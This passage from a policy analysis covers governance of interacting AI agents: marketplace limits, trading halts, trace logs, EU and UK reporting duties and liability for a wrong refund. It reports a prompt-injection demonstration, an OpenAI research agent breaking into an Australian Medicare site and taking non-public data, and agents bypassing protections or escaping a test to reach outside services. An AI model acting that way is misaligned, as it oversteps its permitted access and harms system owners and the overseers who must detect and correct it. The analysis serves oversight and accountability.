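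If the conditions are too burdensome, agents may trade elsewhere. A supplier's agent could offer the retailer 3% off to close the deal in a private chat, with no waiting period and no shared record. The retailer can, and probably should, block unapproved destinations, because attackers use them too. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker.

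Blocking agents from a venue works only on firms that want to stay there. To deal with firms that would leave, a supervisor could apply the most important conditions, such as a verified owner and a waiting period for large deals, to payments as well as to venues. That would remove much of the gain from leaving. Payment rules would not cover barter, cryptocurrency or venues in countries that don't cooperate, and strict ones would also burden small firms that have good reasons to deal directly. It would be sensible to keep the conditions easy to meet for small transactions and apply the demanding ones only to large sums.

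### Limits on total activity

A marketplace can also limit the agents' total activity. Suppose it can process 10,000 requests a second, and 40,000 agents each send one request a second. If the operator caps every agent at one request every five seconds, the load falls to 8,000 requests a second. Like a spending limit, the cap should apply to each owner's agents together, which works only if the marketplace can reliably identify who owns each agent.

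The operator still has to decide who gets the limited capacity. Equal shares are simple but ignore urgency, and charging for requests favours richer owners. Asking agents how urgent their requests are invites them to exaggerate. The operator could give every owner a basic allowance and charge for anything above it, so that exaggeration costs money. It can also slow all agents down as total activity nears a dangerous level, and stop them completely as a last resort.

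### The 2010 flash crash and the halts that followed

Stock markets have the longest experience with stopping automated systems that belong to many owners. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and say algorithmic trading contributed to it.

The joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the events. At 2:32 pm a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no regard to price or time. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders exchanged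 over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The program had mistaken frantic resale for real demand. (CME, the exchange's owner, disputed how much this one sale mattered.)

At 2:45:28 pm CME's systems paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling slowed, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their recent value, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Market-wide halts did not apply because they required a fall of at least 10%, and the Dow Jones index had lost about 9%.

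Regulators and exchanges then added halts at several levels:

| Start | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | A share moves 10% in five minutes | Five-minute pause in that share |
| April 2013 | A large share stays for 15 seconds at the edge of its price band, usually 5% either side of its recent average | Five-minute pause in that share |
| April 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close | 15-minute pause across the market |
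| April 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading closes for the day |

The 2013 price bands replaced the 2010 rule and are the better design, because they first block trades at absurd prices and pause trading in the share only if the pressure continues. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the return to trading was orderly each time.

Halts can also make matters worse. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund is worth the sum of the shares it holds, so when some of those shares stopped trading, nobody could price the fund properly, and its price swung until trading in it was paused too. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market triggered both on the first day. Three days later, it closed within half an hour of opening as investors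 rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and the authorities suspended the scheme that evening.

The Chinese case supports a suggestion by Reid and colleagues that marketplaces should keep their triggers hidden so that agents can't exploit them. However, a secret trigger lets an operator stop trading whenever it likes and claim afterwards that a limit was reached. The operator could publish what happens during a halt and file the exact triggers with the supervisor in advance.

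The precedent suggests that if the price of one lamp doubles in a minute, the operator of the lamp marketplace should first block further orders for that lamp and leave the rest of the market open. The operator would also need rules for orders already in progress, such as letting paid orders ship while unpaid ones wait. Otherwise, a five-minute pause could leave the retailer unable to send a replacement lamp it has promised to a customer.

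Coordinating halts across venues is much harder for agents than it was for shares. US exchanges trade the same shares, answer to one regulator and can all stop on the same signal. If one lamp marketplace closes, thousands of shopping agents may go straight to the next and overload it. Reid and colleagues find that no body has brought the operators together to plan joint halts, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's business. A government could define that protection by law and require the largest marketplaces to warn each other of a halt and rehearse one every year.

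### Agents with no firm behind them

All these levers depend on someone running the agent who can be made to follow a rule. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and combine it with free software such as OpenClaw. No company then hosts the agent, issues its credentials or can switch it off. A person usually still runs the agent, but a supervisor may have no practical way to find them. Reid and colleagues also consider agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and keep running after their owners have lost control. They note that such cases are at the edge of what a deploying organisation can address.

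When agents belong to different organisations, the best place to apply rules is the service that an agent tries to use. The retailer could let an unidentified agent browse its catalogue but require a verified owner, or a deposit, before the agent can reserve stock or claim a refund. Accepting a deposit lets someone with an honest reason for privacy still take part. The deposit should be large enough that the risk of losing it deters abuse. A £5 deposit per reservation would make it expensive to tie up 1,000 lamps, but it would hardly discourage a £240 refund fraud.

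Rules that apply only to declared agents will miss those that pretend to be people. Reid and colleagues observe that the tests websites use to tell humans from software are becoming less reliable. The retailer would do better to attach its limits to the action, so that reserving 50 lamps in a minute requires a deposit whether a person or a program places the order.

This approach protects the services that adopt it, but not against an agent that doesn't need their permission. An agent that breaks into a computer won't present a credential or pay a deposit. Against such an agent, a supervisor has to rely on ordinary computer security, the police, and the companies that rent out computing power, which can at least shut down agents running on their machines.

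## Records, incident reports and legal responsibility

A supervisor can enforce a spending limit or an escalation rule only if somebody can reconstruct what the agents did. The supervisor also has to hear about failures soon enough to act, know which company is legally responsible for them, and have the power to order a change. Even an agent that breaks into a computer usually leaves records with the company that ran it, but the victim and the supervisor may not learn of those records for months.

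### A trace of one wrong refund

A trace is a linked record of the messages, decisions and actions that led to an outcome. Suppose a customer asks the retailer on 3 June why a £60 lamp hasn't arrived. The agents refund the £60 within two minutes, and the lamp arrives the next day. The retailer bought its stock agent from one software firm and its other agents from another. If both firms keep logs, the combined trace might look like this:

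| Step | Follows | Who acted | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | Enquiries agent | "My lamp hasn't come" | Opened a case for a late parcel |
| 2 | Step 1 | Stock agent | Courier's record: in transit, due 4 June. Memory note 31, dated 12 March: treat this courier's late parcels as lost | Reported the parcel lost |
| 3 | Step 2 | Refunds agent | Stock agent's report | Proposed a £60 refund |
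| 4 | Step 3 | Rule layer | Price paid, eligibility check, earlier refunds | Permitted the refund |
| 5 | Step 4 | Payment service | Refunds agent's token | Paid £60 |

Each entry would also record the time, the case number, the version of the model or rules, and the principal on whose authority the agent acted.

The mistake happened at step 2. The stock agent had the courier's correct record, but it also had a note from March, when a strike at the courier was causing losses. The refunds agent then acted reasonably on a false report, and the rule layer permitted a refund that met all its conditions.

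The "information used" column identifies note 31 as the cause. The retailer can have the note deleted and then search for other cases that used it. If it finds 140, each with a £60 refund, it will have traced £8,400 of doubtful payments from one complaint. The search depends on the "follows" column because times alone may not distinguish one case's entries from thousands of others recorded at almost the same moment.

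If the stock agent's supplier keeps no log, the retailer can still see that the refunds agent received a report of a lost parcel, and the courier can confirm that the parcel was in transit. But the retailer can't tell whether the stock agent failed to check the courier's record, misread it, followed a bad note or obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction. Each of these faults needs a different repair. The retailer also has no easy way to find the other 139 refunds. The other two agents' logs are complete but don't help much, because the error began with the stock agent.

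Even a full trace doesn't prove what caused the agent's decision, because it shows only what information the agent had. To test whether the note was the cause, the supplier can rerun step 2 fifty times with the note and fifty times without it. If the agent reports a lost parcel 46 times with the note and once without it, the note is almost certainly the cause. The supplier can run this test only if it has kept the agent's instructions and memory and can still use the same model.

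The model's documentation would not have revealed the fault. It might describe a general tendency to give too much weight to old information, but it would not mention note 31. A firm can use such documentation to choose a model and anticipate problems, but a trace is more useful for investigating a particular failure. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That list is also a good guide to what the log should record.

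### Privacy, storage and tampering

The trace contains the customer's message, which might mention an illness or a hospital stay. Data protection law limits how much personal data firms may keep and for how long. The retailer can put only the order number in the trace and hold the message in a separate store that fewer people can read and that is deleted sooner. The rest of the trace would still lead to note 31. A shared case number also lets the two suppliers link their logs without either seeing all the customer's data.

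In England and Wales, a customer normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so deleting everything after six months could destroy useful evidence and would do little to reduce risk. It seems sensible to keep the bare trace for most of the six years, and the full messages only for cases in dispute.

Storage is cheap for a business like this one. If its agents take 20,000 actions a day and each log entry is 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words of text, the log grows by one gigabyte a day. Six months of entries would fit on an ordinary memory card. Coding agents produce far more data, but most firms will find it harder to read the log than to store it.

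Whoever caused a failure may want to alter the record of it. Software can make such changes detectable by storing with each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code computed from that entry's full text. If someone removes note 31 from step 2, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches the one stored with step 3. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the retailer should send the latest one each day to an outsider, such as its auditor.

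Fingerprints can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote, but the retailer can look for missing entries by comparing the log with its bank statement. If the bank paid 412 refunds and the log contains 409, three are missing. The harness and the payment service, rather than the agents, should write the entries.

### EU duties to log, monitor and report

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's performance after sale. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

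The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. It therefore leaves open whether the log of the retailer's hiring agent has to identify the memory notes behind each ranking. A technical standard could settle this, but the one covering logging was still a working draft in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. This is one of the few places where the Act directly addresses the problems of connected agents. A provider can't do this analysis well if the other systems' owners won't share their logs.

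Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if a malfunction or other event involving the system leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports.

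| Incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | Most capable models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and a first report may be incomplete. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, it starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. After an Article 73 report, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

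If the hiring agent rejected applicants in breach of discrimination law after December 2027, when these duties begin to apply to it, its provider would have up to 15 days to report the incident. None of these duties would apply to the wrong refund, or even to all 140 together. It is reasonable not to require reports of such errors, since a public authority could do little with a file on every misdirected £60, but it is less reasonable not to require logs, because a firm needs them to find out whether a small error is part of a larger one.

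### A breach that took 83 days to report

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

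| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026).

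The main problem with the delay was that the weakness went unfixed. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and the people who could fix this did not know about it for 83 days. Anyone else who found the same method could have used it. Late notice also makes it harder to check a company's account of what happened, because the server's own logs may no longer go back far enough.

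A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the Code's five-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. The first 54 days of the delay passed before OpenAI detected the incident. It found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it had the records but had not read the relevant ones. An automatic alert when a research agent starts sending commands to a government server would have shortened the delay more than any reporting deadline.

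A rule that sets a reporting deadline would also have to specify the right recipient. EU incident reports go to the authorities, so the owner of the affected computer has to hear about the incident from them. Data protection law gives an organisation that holds personal data 72 hours to report a breach, but the organisation can't report a breach it doesn't know about. A better rule would require the company that ran the agent to notify the owner directly, at a contact point that someone monitors day and night.

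Services Australia could have found traces of an intrusion on its own server, but other actions by agents leave the victim almost no evidence. For example, an agent under test might submit a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The tip would look like one from a person, so detectives could spend weeks investigating somebody innocent. The decisive evidence would be in the logs of the company that ran the agent, and the police would depend on that company to read them and contact the police.

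### Who answers for the refund

Responsibility for an agent's mistake usually falls on several parties, and what each owes depends on who is asking.

| Party | What it controls | What it answers for in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its documentation | Accurate information to firms that build on the model |
| System provider | The agent's software, memory and logs | Faults in the agent, under its contract with the retailer |
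| Deployer (the retailer) | Permissions, rules and choice of suppliers | The outcome, to customers and supervisors |
| User (the customer) | What they tell the agents | False claims |

The retailer is responsible to the customer no matter which agent made the mistake. If an honest customer had lost £60 instead, they could hold the retailer responsible without knowing that the stock agent existed. In this case the customer gained, and the retailer can normally reclaim money it paid by mistake.

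Dividing the loss between the companies is harder and depends largely on the trace. If the contract required the supplier to delete old notes and note 31 should have expired in April, the supplier is probably at fault. If an employee of the retailer had switched off the deletion of old notes, the retailer is. If the model misread "in transit" as "lost" with no note involved, the supplier may blame the AI developer, whose standard terms probably exclude most such claims. Without the entry for step 2, each company can blame another, and the retailer will usually bear the loss because it has already paid.

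New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, which gives makers a reason not to hide their logs. But makers only have to disclose evidence they have, so one that never kept a log may be better placed than one that did. Courts can reduce this advantage, because they can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The rules don't cover purely financial losses or claims by businesses, so they don't help with the refund.

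UK financial regulation assigns responsibility more clearly. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives are personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. As Albu reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built an AI system or bought it. A bank in the retailer's position could still sue its supplier, but a named executive would have a strong personal reason to insist on good logs before signing the contract.

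### What the UK regulators expect and can order

An agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to the UK regulators' joint statement of 30 October 2026 from the DRCF, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026).

According to DRCF (2026), the 16 November letter to ministers sets out what the regulators expect from firms. KBY Technologies summarises published accounts of these expectations. Firms must check before launch whether they need authorisation, and must guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They must assess later product changes against the same requirements. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their own duties to customers. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that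 firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO, the data protection regulator, had already made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

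When Meta launched its personal agent in November, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) confirmed that Meta is responsible for the product's compliance with data protection law. Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, through which the ICO could learn of problems much earlier than through a formal investigation. The scheme's value will depend on what Meta chooses to report, although the ICO can demand information if the scheme proves inadequate.

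The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that arranges loans, gives financial advice or makes payments may need authorisation, even if its maker calls itself a technology company. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that starts by presenting information could also come under regulation when its maker adds functions. The FCA therefore plans to keep assessing these products as they change.

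Financial firms also have to prepare for customers who use AI agents to act for them. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer gets help when something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liability they would take on if they did. A firm that recorded the agent's identity, the customer's consent and the limits of the agent's authority with each payment would have most of the evidence it needs in a dispute.

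The four regulators have different powers, which come from laws that predate these agents.

| Regulator | What it can order | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| ICO (personal data) | Hand over information, undergo an audit, change or stop the use of data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Competition and Markets Authority (consumer law) | Stop a breach and compensate customers | 10% of worldwide turnover |
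| FCA (financial services) | Restrict a firm's business or withdraw its authorisation | No fixed limit |
| Ofcom (online safety) | Fix failures in a service's safety measures | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Ofcom's authority over agents is the least obvious. The law firm Ashurst notes that an agent that gathers information from several websites could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content. The retailer's refunds agent searches only the retailer's own records, so the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would oversee it.

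### Whether existing law is enough

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson saying in September 2026 that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also says the duties on the most capable models apply from the start of training until retirement. UK regulators take a similar view of their own laws, and the FCA says it does not plan extra rules for AI. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance did not recommend a separate regime, according to the law firm Freeths in *FCA's Mills Review*. However, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) described the FCA in July as calling for tougher AI rules. The two accounts may be compatible, since a regulator can apply existing rules more strictly.

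This position's strength is that laws about outcomes don't go out of date when the technology changes. If a mistake leaves a shop owing a customer £60, the shop owes it whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or three agents made the mistake. Rules written for the agents of 2026 could be obsolete by the time they take effect, as the repeated delays to the AI Act suggest.

Critics point first to divided duties. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, TheCityUK, which represents the UK financial industry, asked for clarity on how existing rules apply where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. UK regulators acknowledged the problem in April 2026, when their forum warned that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators*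 (2026). The warning is consistent with their October statement, because a law can apply to agents that nobody yet supervises well.

The EU's technical standards are late. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy research group, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Authorities may also lack the means to inspect these systems. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has strong legal powers but needs more resources and technical expertise. The European Commission has invited bids from outside contractors to help evaluate the safety and security of agents, which suggests its own capacity is limited.

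It is also unclear how the AI Act applies to incidents during testing, because the Act regulates products and is built around the moment they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model before its release. A practical problem, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can answer an order by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the problem.

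Some failures call for enforcement more than for new law. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The AI Office had no power to enforce this requirement until August.

Existing law handles the £60 refund for the late lamp fairly well. The retailer can ask the customer to return the money and can claim against its supplier, both without involving a public authority.

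Suppose instead that the stock agent's note says this courier's delivery records are always right, and the agents refuse refunds to 140 honest customers whose parcels never came. Each customer has a legal right to £60, and the CMA could fine the retailer. But each customer sees only their own refusal, and few will go to court over £60. The retailer may notice nothing, because wrong refusals look much like correct ones in its monthly totals. The CMA could investigate, but it could not use its legal powers to obtain the stock agent's log if the supplier never kept one.

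In this version somebody is responsible, as the regulators say, but the critics are right that nobody may be able to prove what happened. Their other criticisms matter less here. Finished standards would not help, because the rules they support, on high-risk systems, don't cover refunds. Access to the model would not help either, because the fault is in a note that the model's developer has never seen. The rules lack a requirement that whoever supplies an agent that can grant or refuse money keep a linked trace and share it with the firm that uses the agent.

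A large retailer could and should obtain the same thing by contract, but a small shop has to accept the supplier's standard terms, which is the best argument for putting the duty into law. The rule could exempt agents that handle only trivial sums, but it should count the total across all of a supplier's customers, since 140 small losses may be spread over 140 shops.

Services Australia had no agreement with OpenAI covering the agent's access, so it had no contractual right to prompt notice. Only a law can give such an organisation that right. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. That legislation could set a deadline for notifying the owner of an affected system.
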